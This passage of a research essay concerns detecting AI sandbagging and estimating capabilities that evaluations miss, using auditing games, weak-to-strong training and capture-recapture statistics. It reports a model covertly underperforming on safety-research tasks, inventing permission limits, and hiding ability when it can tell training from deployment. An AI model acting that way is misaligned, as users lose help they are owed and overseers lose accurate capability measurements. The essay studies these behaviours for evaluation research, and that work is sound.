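| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without written decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any written ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suggests that the model considers the tasks "sketchy" but avoids refusing openly. The last row of the table supports this, because the gap almost disappears in runs where Astra expressed not even a brief ethical doubt. Instructions to be careful also widened the gap by half, as one would expect if caution were the cause. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks safety research resembles the requests that models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger an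 outright refusal.

The exclusions do not prove that unease caused the poor work. Astra may have expressed doubt mostly on tasks where it would have struggled anyway, although the matched pairs make this less likely. OpenAI searched many reasoning records and found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its deployment or strategically obstruct safety research. This is only moderately reassuring, because OpenAI says it would probably miss covert sandbagging and does not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

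Even an uneasy model could have told the user what it was leaving out. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argues that an aligned model would just say it did not want to help, and that covert underperformance seems unjustifiable. In employees' everyday use of OpenAI's coding product, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These rates are probably too low, because the model often underperformed without writing down any such decision.

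Training seems to have produced the difference between Astra and Sol, though OpenAI has not identified the exact cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during Astra's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. In some tests, one of the automatic graders that assign these rewards scored covert underperformance higher than open refusal or full effort. OpenAI also found that one set of training examples made models more likely to invent limits on what they were permitted to do. The gap disappeared when OpenAI subtracted that set's effect from the finished model's parameters, but further experiments did not show that the examples alone could explain the behaviour.

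None of these coding tasks tested dangerous capabilities, but they are relevant because capture-the-flag exercises and similar tests require work that could make a model like Astra uneasy, such as developing exploits. It is unknown whether unease has the same effect in those tests. If it does, an evaluator would miss more than a third of Astra's ability and almost none of Sol's, and there would be too few refusals to explain the difference.

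GPT-6.2 Astra shows how hard it is to identify sandbagging from scores alone. Its results fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biology tests, and thezvi guesses that the model recognised the tests and was less inclined to do well. Among external testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. OpenAI had also changed which high-risk requests the model refuses. A small decline could come from sandbagging, refusals or the choice of tests, and greater evaluation awareness does not show which.

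### A blinded attempt to find underperforming models

Researchers can check how well evaluators detect hidden underperformance by using model organisms, since they already know which of these models underperform. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, did this in a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform on some tasks unless a password was present, which let the researchers later verify what each could really do. The other three were not trained to underperform, but some had harmless quirks that might look suspicious.

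The blue team had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging, without knowing which ones were. The tasks covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, noughts and crosses, and capture-the-flag exercises. A model counted as a sandbagger if it scored at least 10 points higher with the password on at least one of these. The blue team spent 160 person-hours studying the models without training them, then another 80 with permission to fine-tune them.

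| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate without training | Blue team's estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on capture-the-flag | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Without training access, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", the model that underperformed most widely. With training access, it classified Cedar and Maple correctly but misclassified Oak, so it got two out of five right. The team's estimates may exaggerate its confidence, because to win it had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model no more than 50%.

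Reading transcripts caused many of the false alarms. For example, Yew was an ordinary small model presented as a larger one, so the blue team expected more of it and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. In an easier trial game, where the red team had made little effort to disguise the models, transcript reading had caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. It therefore seems to work on obvious but not careful sandbagging.

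Prompting misled the blue team because honest models differ in how they respond to prompts. The team tried many prompts on every model and looked for unexpected improvements, reasoning that a sandbagger had more hidden ability for a prompt to bring out. But several honest models improved at least as much as Cedar, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. Comparing each model with a trusted reference model did not help, since a prompt that barely improved the reference model could greatly improve another honest one.

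Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, came closer. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks and lower ones when the researchers supplied the password. But they also raised false alarms on honest models and failed to detect Oak's underperformance. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on their readings.

### Why removing concealment is easier than detecting it

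The most effective method in the game was to fine-tune each model on a single correct demonstration of the task. The blue team trained the model repeatedly on a transcript of a stronger model succeeding and kept the version that improved most. Cedar then did better than it had with its password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's capture-the-flag tasks, but after the game the researchers found that one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points, so it also recovered fully.

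The same training also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, and a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

A sharp rise in a model's score after training is weaker evidence of sandbagging if honest models can show it too. Suppose that 5 models in 100 sandbag, and that training sharply raises the scores of all 5 and of a fifth of the 95 honest models. An evaluator who flagged every model with a sharp rise would flag 5 sandbaggers and 19 honest models, so only 21% of the flagged models would be sandbagging.

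An evaluator who only wants to measure a model's capabilities can use its score after training, whether the earlier score was low because of sandbagging, an unfamiliar format or something else. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the evaluation task itself to remove possible sandbagging, even though they cannot yet reliably detect it.

The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, though, compared with about 35 for the demonstration. Some of that extra gain may come from new learning rather than ability the model had at release, as the noughts-and-crosses results clearly did.

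Other kinds of training worked less well. Training on one task removed Cedar's underperformance on most others, but this did not work on a model like Oak that underperformed selectively, so an evaluator would need a demonstration for each kind of dangerous task. Training the models not to refuse did not improve either sandbagger's performance. A helpful-only model, which evaluators usually test to avoid refusals, could therefore still underperform in secret.

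The game involved only ten models, including those in the trial, and one blue team, so it cannot establish a general detection rate. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Taylor and colleagues also warn that artificial sandbaggers may be easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms because of its own goals. On the other hand, their models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so monitors could not catch them planning to, whereas a naturally occurring sandbagger might reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

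### Training with supervisors weaker than the model

A correct demonstration is easy to obtain for a science question but may not exist for a task that no human or trusted model can do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) had already studied how a weaker supervisor could bring out a stronger model's abilities, in models that were not trying to hide them. It measured success as

(strong model trained by weak supervisor − weak supervisor) / (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor),

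where each term is a performance score. The result is 0 if the strong model does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches its full performance.

In a study described by The Decoder, Ryd and colleagues (2026) extended the question to models that deliberately underperform. A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. A blue team then tried to restore its performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems. The blue team had ten verified answers and two weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The red team knew the blue team's methods in advance and could prepare for them, so the results should be conservative.

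The table compares the training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a supervisor or a known solution determines the reward.

| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers of Llama 3.1 8B's standard | 40% in mathematics |
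| Supervised fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost nothing in most runs |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1 8B |

Reinforcement learning alone failed for two reasons. With a weak supervisor, the model learned to write convincing but wrong answers, so its rewards rose without any gain in accuracy. Using the ten verified answers prevented this, but the model so rarely gave a correct answer that it had almost no rewards to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning disrupted the habit of answering wrongly, so the model then produced some correct answers that reinforcement learning could reward.

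Methods that prepare every model by reinforcement learning before comparing them could backfire if a model is deliberately underperforming. Wang and Heckel's method, for instance, mostly rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. If that answer is deliberately wrong, the training could strengthen the concealment, although nobody appears to have tested this on a deliberately underperforming model.

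Even the combined method depended on the model not being able to tell training from deployment. When Ryd and colleagues gave it cues that distinguished the two, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, supervised fine-tuning reduced the sandbagging, but reinforcement learning then partly restored it, because the model had learned to answer correctly during training and keep underperforming afterwards.

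As in the auditing game, the underperformance was artificial and may have been shallower than a habit a model developed on its own. The tasks were also short, and a model doing a long research or programming project would have many more chances to make mistakes that look accidental.

The drop in mathematics shows how an evaluator could treat two models equally and still get unequal results because one is more aware than the other. Suppose two sandbagging models can each solve 80 of 100 problems, and both receive the same training from the same weak supervisor. If only one can tell training from deployment, then at the recovery rates Ryd and colleagues measured, it would solve about 29 problems after training and the other would solve about 70.

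## Estimating what was missed from repeated tests

The evaluator in the earlier example could have run the cyber suite twice and used the overlap between the tasks model B passed each time to help estimate how many it could do. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations when they cannot see every animal, and much of their theory deals with animals that are not equally easy to catch.

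Capture-recapture methods estimate the size of an unknown population, which could be the hazardous tasks that one AI model can do. Occupancy models estimate how many places on a known list contain a species that surveyors can overlook. An evaluator could use occupancy models to estimate how many AI models on a known list have a dangerous capability that tests can miss. Researchers have applied related statistics to language models, but apparently not to dangerous-capability evaluations.

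### Two tests and their overlap

To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist catches n₁ fish, marks them and puts them back. Once they have mixed with the others, the ecologist catches n₂ fish and counts the m that carry a mark. If all the fish are equally easy to catch, the marked share of the second catch, m/n₂, should be about the same as the marked share of the whole lake, n₁/N. Rearranging gives an estimate of the total:

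N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The tasks an AI model can do correspond to the fish, and the tasks it passes in one run correspond to a catch. Suppose a model can do 100 hazardous tasks and passes each with probability 0.5 on any run. On average, it passes 50 tasks in each of two runs, and 25 of them are the same. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 tasks. The evaluator has seen the model pass 75 different tasks and correctly infers that it can do another 25.

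Suppose instead that the model passes half of those tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. It still passes 50 per run, 45 from one half and 5 from the other. But it passes 0.81 × 50 + 0.01 × 50 = 41 of them both times, so the estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The evaluator has seen the model pass 59 different tasks and concludes that about 2 were missed, when the true number is 41.

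The estimate is too low because the tasks with a high detection probability turn up in both runs and make the test look more thorough than it is. If p̄ is the average detection probability and V is its variance across tasks, two runs of the same test give an estimate of about

N / (1 + V/p̄²).

With p̄ at 0.5 and V at 0.16, the estimate is 100/1.64, or 61. Differences between tasks always lower this estimate, because a variance cannot be negative. With two different tests, the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose one test detects half the tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and the second test does the reverse. They then have only 9 passes in common, and the estimate is 278.

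*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains enough data to check the formula against a known total. The study tested eight models on 265 real software changes, each with a known security flaw. Here the flaws are the fish, and each model's findings are a catch. GPT-6 Sol found 202 flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol found 148, with 144 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 208. Together the two models found 206. An analyst who did not know the true total would have concluded that they had missed about 2 flaws, when they had missed 59. The two models come from the same developer and ran in the same scaffold, which may help explain why they missed so many of the same flaws.

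All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. Given how many flaws each model found, the expected number would have been about 0.05 if their misses were independent. Yang and colleagues cannot say whether the excess comes from harder flaws, overly strict marking criteria, errors by the language model that judged the answers, or similar training data. Claude Opus 5.5 found six of the 23 in a scaffold designed for security work, which completed 22 of the 23 tasks. A flaw that eight models miss in ordinary scaffolds can therefore still have a reasonable chance of being found in another one.

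### The same counts from different totals

An evaluator cannot tell from the counts that the estimate of 61 is wrong. A model that could do exactly 61 tasks, and passed each with probability 0.82, would also pass about 50 in each run and 41 in both. The counts are therefore the same whether the model can do 61 tasks that are all easy to detect or 100 tasks of which half are hard to detect. A suite ten times as large would not help, because it would only multiply all the counts by ten.

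Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it predict the same data. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that population size is non-identifiable whenever animals differ in how easy they are to detect. Populations of very different sizes can produce practically the same observations under different, reasonable assumptions about how detectability varies. *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments* (Huggins, 2001) had already concluded that population size is not identifiable unless the analyst imposes conditions.

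A third run would distinguish between these two explanations. With 61 equally detectable tasks, the model would pass about 5 of them in exactly one of the three runs, compared with 13 or 14 under the explanation with 100 tasks. However, other pairs of explanations would still fit all three runs. To estimate a total from the counts, the evaluator has to assume something about how detection probabilities vary across tasks.

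### Ten misses by a capable model

The same difficulty arises when the question is which models have a capability. In an occupancy model, ψ is the share of places where the species lives, or here the share of models with the capability, and p is the chance that one test reveals it. If no test gives a false positive, the probability that K tests of a model all find nothing is

(1 − ψ) + ψ(1 − p)ᴷ.

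The first term covers models without the capability, and the second covers capable models that every test missed. One test per model is enough to estimate only the product ψp, but repeated tests can separate the two factors. Suppose that, out of 100 models, 15 pass both of two tests, 30 pass exactly one and 55 pass neither. If each test has 30 passes, the overlap formula gives 60 capable models. Only 45 of them have passed a test, so the other 15 must be among the 55 that passed neither. A model that fails both tests therefore has a 15/55, or 27%, chance of being capable.

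That calculation assumes that the capability is equally easy to detect in all 60 models. Suppose half of the capable models reveal it on half their attempts and the rest never do, perhaps because they always refuse. The average detection probability is then 0.25 per attempt. An evaluator who treats ten attempts as independent chances at this rate will put the risk of missing a capable model at 0.75¹⁰, or 6%. The true risk is 50%, because half of the capable models will never reveal the capability, however often the evaluator repeats the test, and the other half will almost always reveal it within ten attempts.

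The error also affects conclusions about individual models. If half the models on the list have the capability, Kaur's formula, which assumes independent attempts, would give a 5% chance that a particular model has it after ten tests have failed to reveal it. The correct figure is 33%.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over a varied group is always at least (1 − p̄)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, p̄ is the group's average p, and n is the number of attempts. They study one model's repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty, but the same algebra applies to different models under one test. With two or more attempts, any variation in p therefore raises the average chance that every attempt fails. As n grows, that chance falls toward the share of the group for which p is zero.

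Repeated attempts also carry less information about an average than their number suggests. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts by the same model, n attempts determine the average success rate as precisely as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. In the example ρ is one third, so ten attempts are worth 2.5 and no number of attempts is worth more than 3. Bay and Yearick caution that this figure describes the precision of an average, and that the chance of missing everything needs the separate calculation above.

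Measured correlations can be higher than one third. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge, ten times each, whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. On the half of the data with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between a model's repeated judgments of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgments therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The variation was between questions rather than between models, but the result shows how little repetition can add when a model keeps making the same mistake on the same item.

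### Assuming a pattern of detection probabilities

A mixture model divides the capable models, or the tasks that one model can do, into a few groups with a detection probability for each. A beta-binomial model lets the probability vary continuously instead. It draws each p from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average is α/(α + β), and the chance of missing something n times in a row is

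B(α, β + n) / B(α, β),

where B is a standard mathematical function called the beta function. For large n this falls in proportion to n^(−α), much more slowly than (1 − p̄)ⁿ. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the same pattern for language models that make many attempts at a set of problems.

The table shows the share of capable models that every attempt misses under three assumptions, all with an average detection probability of 0.25.

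| Attempts | All models at 0.25 | Beta distribution, α = 0.5 and β = 1.5 | Half at 0.5, half at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 56% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 6% | 34% | 50% |
| 100 | below 0.1% | 11% | 50% |

The last two columns match after one attempt and after two because their distributions have the same average and variance, so an evaluator with only two attempts per model could not tell them apart. A hundred attempts would find most of the capable models under the beta distribution but only half under the other.

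Beta-binomial models work well when every probability is above zero. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used one to predict how often language models would succeed within up to 1,000 attempts, from far fewer attempts per problem. The problems came from mathematics, programming contests and a set of harmful requests. They checked the predictions against records of 10,000 attempts per problem and found them more accurate than those of earlier methods, some of which predicted success rates above 100%. Part of the gain may come from making most of their attempts on the problems that had produced the fewest successes.

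Of these studies, the one by Kazdan and colleagues is the closest to AI safety because it includes harmful requests, but those requests measure willingness rather than capability. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that every problem has some chance of success on each fresh attempt. If a model refuses a task every time, that assumption is false, and a fitted beta distribution would predict successes that never happen. Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, they could not measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

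Choosing the wrong statistical model can badly distort the estimate. When Zhang and Martinez fitted a model that treated repeated judgments as independent, its 95% intervals for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers contained the true rate in none of 42 settings. A beta-binomial model's intervals contained it in 90% of the settings on the balanced data and 57% on a harder set. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and ten judgments per item, even the beta-binomial model estimated a total error rate of about 6% when the true rate was 25%.

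### Why a good fit does not settle the total

Ecologists have fitted these models to data on real animals for decades. For example, *Mixture Models for Estimating the Size of a Closed Population* (Dorazio and Royle, 2003) compared three kinds of model on recaptures of snowshoe hares and counts of bird species. Researchers have since disputed whether the estimates can be trusted.

In *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) defended the models by proving that enough repeated tests will determine the population size if the analyst knows which family the detection probabilities come from. This takes at least three tests for a beta distribution and at least 2m for a mixture of m groups, so an evaluator who believes that tasks fall into two groups would need at least four. In both cases, every animal must have some chance of being caught.

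In a reply published with the paper, Link accepted the proof but argued that nobody knows which family of distributions is correct. To apply his four-test example to an AI model, suppose an evaluator has seen the model pass 65 tasks: 28 once, 18 twice, 12 three times and 7 all four times. These counts exactly fit both the beta distribution in the table above and a mixture in which three quarters of the tasks have a detection probability of 0.25 and the rest 0.75. The mixture implies that the model can do about 85 tasks, while the beta distribution implies about 128. Fitting either family alone gives a definite answer, but the counts provide no basis for choosing between them.

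More tests would distinguish those two distributions, but not every plausible pair. In another example from the reply, a beta distribution and a different bell-shaped family of curves predict almost the same counts over seven tests, but for every 100 animals seen, one implies a total of about 227 and the other about 165. Excluding animals that are nearly impossible to catch doesn't solve the problem either. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) describes two populations in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six rounds. The two produce identical data, yet for every 100 animals seen, one has 22 unseen and the other 15.

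Holzmann's side is right that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but an evaluator of AI models has less reason to make those assumptions than an ecologist does. Refusals, unsuitable scaffolds and deliberate underperformance can each leave some tasks with a detection probability near zero while the model passes the others easily. A smooth curve such as a beta distribution may fit the observed passes well and still be wrong about the tasks the model never passed. An evaluator who fits several families of distributions can at least report the range of totals they give.

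### A minimum for what was missed

A more modest aim is to estimate the least that the tests could have missed. The statistician Anne Chao proposed such an estimate in 1984. If n is the number of different tasks that the model has passed, f₁ the number it has passed exactly once and f₂ the number it has passed exactly twice, then after T tests the estimate is

n + (T − 1)/T × f₁² / (2f₂).

Many tasks seen only once suggest that the tests narrowly missed many more, while many seen twice suggest that the tests have found most of what they can. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to composers and musical works missing from historical collections, stresses that the result is a minimum. This is true only on average, because chance can push an estimate from a small sample above the true total.

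The table applies the formula to the average counts for the model that can do 100 tasks, half with a detection probability of 0.9 and half with 0.1. The last column shows the estimate if the second half had a detection probability of zero.

| Tests | Different tasks passed | Chao's estimate | Estimate if half have probability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 61 | 50 |
| 3 | 64 | 68 | 50 |
| 5 | 70 | 97 | 50 |
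| 10 | 83 | 100 | 50 |

After two tests, Chao's estimate equals the overlap estimate of 61. After five, it is close to the true number, although the model has passed only 70 different tasks. Repeating the tests is therefore well worth doing when detection is unlikely but possible. If half the tasks have no chance of detection, the estimate stays at 50 and looks more certain with each test.

Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, assumed no family of distributions for the detection probabilities. They showed that one standard way of fitting the data converges on the highest lower bound the data can support for the undetected share. This answers part of Link's objection, because the lower bound is identifiable even if the total is not. For a safety decision, though, the bound is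 still only a minimum, as a test score is.

A related method, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that have appeared exactly once. If 80 of 1,000 answers from a model appear only once, the estimated chance that the next answer will be new is 8%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for this estimate that holds however common or rare the answers are, provided that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. With 1,000 answers, the estimate has a 95% probability of being within about 16 percentage points of the true chance. An 8% estimate is therefore compatible with a true chance of over 20%, although the error will usually be much smaller than 16 points.

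The method also depends on deciding when two answers count as the same. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses both Good and Turing's estimate and Chao's, groups answers by shared words. It warns that paraphrases then count as separate items, which inflates the number of items seen only once and makes the unseen part look larger. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses similar methods to estimate how many distinct meanings a model can produce in response to a prompt. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to the risk that a machine-learning system will meet situations for which it has too little data. None of these studies estimates how many dangerous tasks a model can do.

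### Estimating how many theorems a model knows

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure a model's unseen ability. The researchers asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They used the rarely named theorems to estimate how many more would appear if they asked 100 times as many questions. The table shows results for five of the nine models.

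| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

If the estimated totals are right, the last column gives each model's average detection probability across theorems, which varies more than fourfold under one prompt. The correction also reverses some rankings. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o but has a lower estimated total, because a larger share of ChatGPT-4o's theorems appeared rarely.

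It is less clear how far to trust the totals. To test the method, the researchers hid part of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but they extended the data by a factor of three at most, compared with 100 for the totals in the table. The estimator uses only theorems named a handful of times. With its most common setting, each theorem named once adds about 8 to the estimate and each theorem named twice subtracts about 26, so a modest change in how the researchers merge names could change the total a great deal. Extending the data by a factor of 100 also makes the estimates more variable, as the researchers acknowledge.

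A more basic problem is that the estimated total depends on the prompt. Clearer instructions raised both the number of theorems named and the total, which could not happen if the total measured only what the model knew. The study estimates a total of 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a much stronger model, so this is hardly a credible ranking of their mathematical knowledge. More likely, Claude kept naming the same well-known theorems. The method estimates what a model would eventually produce if the evaluator continued in the same way, so it misses knowledge that the prompt never brings out.

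Applying the method to dangerous capabilities would raise further problems. Li and colleagues point out that naming a theorem is not the same as understanding it, and that their method needs items that are easy to count and verify. Proof techniques would be hard to count because one proof may combine several. Hazardous projects in biology or cybersecurity usually combine many skills, so those skills would be hard to count too. The method might suit a test of hazardous facts, but the counts would not show refusals, so a model that declined every question about one subject would appear to have a smaller but complete body of knowledge.

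### Traits that predict detection

If the evaluator can observe what makes some tasks harder to detect, much of the bias disappears. In the example with 100 tasks, suppose the evaluator knows which half of the suite each task belongs to, perhaps because one half uses an answer format that the model often gets wrong. Applying the overlap formula to each half separately gives

45 × 45 / 40.5 = 50 and 5 × 5 / 0.5 = 50,

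which adds up to the correct total of 100. The second estimate is fragile, however. It rests on an average overlap of half a task, so in practice the overlap will often be zero, in which case the formula gives no answer at all.

Around 1990 the statisticians Richard Huggins and Juha Alho separately developed a more flexible version, in which detection probability depends on measured traits such as an animal's sex or weight. The method estimates how each trait changes the chance of capture, then uses that chance to weight each captured animal. An animal with a 20% chance of being caught at least once during the study counts as five animals, itself and four that escaped. The sum of the weights estimates the population size. An evaluator could use the same arithmetic with traits such as a task's length or how closely it resembles an attack. The method can't account for a type of task that the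 AI model never passes, because there are no passes to weight.

The observed traits also have to explain most of the variation, and obvious candidates may not. Zhang and Martinez asked models to rate the difficulty of each item they judged. The ratings explained between 0% and 35% of the extra variation in the judgments, and less than 15% for four of the six models they could compare. A model's difficulty ratings would therefore have been a poor substitute for its detection probabilities.

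Occupancy models can use traits too, but they need some thoroughly surveyed cases for calibration, as a recent example from geology shows. People are more likely to record a landslide near a road than one in a remote valley. *Occupancy Modelling of Biased Landslide Inventories* (2026) accounts for this by using terrain to model where landslides happen and access to model which ones people record. It also includes one thorough survey of a limited area, to which it assigns a detection probability of 0.99. Without this survey, a low number of records could mean either few landslides or poor recording.

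For AI models, the thorough survey could be a set of models that evaluators had fine-tuned and tested with large budgets. The harder requirement to meet is a trait that affects detection but is unrelated to ability. A model's refusal rate may not qualify, because the more capable models declined more often in Dementaviciute and colleagues' persuasion tests. If a trait affects both, an occupancy model may mistake lower detection for lower ability, or the reverse. There are also few frontier models compared with the thousands of grid cells on a map, and models built from the same base are not independent observations. Statistical models that relate scores to both ability and test method need a similar separation, but they use more detailed data on individual tasks.

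### Two imperfect tests and no known truth

The methods described so far mostly assume that a pass is genuine. A model that cheats or guesses can also pass, so an evaluator may need to estimate false positives as well as misses. Doctors face the same problem when they have two imperfect tests for a disease and no reliable way to find out who has it. Latent class methods treat each patient's true condition as unknown and infer it from the pattern of test results.

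In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two tests can be enough if doctors give both to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population produces four counts, for patients who test positive on both tests, on only the first, on only the second, or on neither. Given the size of the population, any three counts determine the fourth, so the two populations together provide six independent counts. The six unknowns are the rate of the disease in each population and the rates of false positives and false negatives for each test. The equations can therefore have a solution, but only if we assume that each test is equally accurate in both populations and that the two tests' errors are independent among patients with the same true condition.

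Both assumptions look doubtful for AI models. An evaluator might choose older and newer models as the two populations, since a dangerous capability is probably more common among newer ones. But a test with a fixed token budget understates the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones, so it would not be equally accurate for both.

The second assumption fails when both tests miss the same models. Suppose 50 of 100 newer models and 20 of 100 older ones have a capability. Two tests never give false positives, and each detects 60% of the capable models. If their misses are independent, 18 newer models pass both tests and 24 pass only one, which shows that the tests are imperfect. If both tests detect the same 60%, 30 newer models and 12 older ones pass both, and no model passes only one. Because the tests agree perfectly, Hui and Walter's method would estimate that both are perfectly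 accurate and that 30% of newer models and 12% of older ones have the capability, when the true figures are 50% and 20%.

Two tests are likely to share misses of this kind when they elicit capabilities in the same way. In Che and colleagues' experiments, prompting revealed almost none of one unlearned model's hidden biology knowledge, but fine-tuning recovered most of it. Two different sets of prompts would probably both have missed that knowledge. A prompting test and a fine-tuning test are less likely to miss the same abilities, though a model that can tell training from deployment might hide an ability from both.

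Statisticians have developed models that allow two tests to share errors, and *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares two types of these models in simulations. They have more unknowns, so they need more tests or stronger assumptions. For panels of language models acting as judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) recommends looking for leftover correlations between the judges before using a method that assumes independence. This check can find partly shared errors, but it can't find any if every judge makes exactly the same ones, because the judges then never disagree.

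A few cases with a known answer can help more than many extra tests. Zhang and Martinez supplied the true answers for 10% of the items. In the settings where the judges did better than chance, this reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The gain is somewhat overstated, because they chose the sample to have nearly the same proportion of correct answers as the full set. The known cases did not make the method better at identifying which of the remaining answers were correct. An evaluator with a few models of known ability might therefore learn roughly how many others have a dangerous capability and still not know which ones.

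## Separating a model's ability from its response to the test method

Occupancy and latent class methods treat a capability as either present or absent in a model. Most evaluations produce more detailed data, with a pass or fail for each model on each task, sometimes under several scaffolds or budgets. A regression can use all these results to estimate how able each model is and how much each test method helps or hinders it.

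### Ability, difficulty and method in one equation

Let P(i,j,s) be the chance that model i passes task j under method s. The regression works with the log-odds of passing, ln(P / (1 − P)), because these can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, log-odds of 1 mean 73%, and log-odds of −1 mean 27%. The equation is

log-odds of P(i,j,s) = θ(i) − b(j) + m(s) + d(i,s).

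Here θ(i) is the model's ability and b(j) is the task's difficulty. The method's average effect over all models is m(s), which is positive for a scaffold that helps most of them. The model-by-method term, d(i,s), is how much better or worse model i does under method s than the other three terms predict. If every model responded to a method the same way, d(i,s) would be zero for all of them. The heterogeneity is how much d(i,s) varies from model to model, expressed in log-odds instead of as a detection probability.

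The same value of d changes a model's success rate more in the middle of the scale than at the ends. A d of −1 lowers a 50% chance of success to 27%, but a 95% chance only to about 87%. A badly suited scaffold therefore lowers scores only slightly on easy tasks, which fits the small gap that Starace found for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA's easiest questions. The equation describes consistent refusals poorly, because a chance of zero corresponds to log-odds of minus infinity.

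If the evaluator uses only one method, only the sum of θ(i) and d(i,s) can be estimated. A model with an ability of 1 and a d of −1 has the same chance of success on every task as a model with an ability of 0 and a d of 0. More tasks and runs make the estimate of the sum more precise but don't show how to divide it. An analyst who leaves d out of the equation in effect attributes the whole sum to ability.

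AISI has its own software for such regressions. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it in *HiBayES* on 11,650 attempts at GAIA's tasks. They ran OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort and estimated the effect of effort separately for each model at each difficulty level, which is a model-by-method term. More effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, but it helped o1 only on the easy and intermediate tasks. On most tasks, the models passed either every attempt or none, so a beta-binomial version of the regression fitted better than an ordinary one.

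### A ranking that depends on the scaffold

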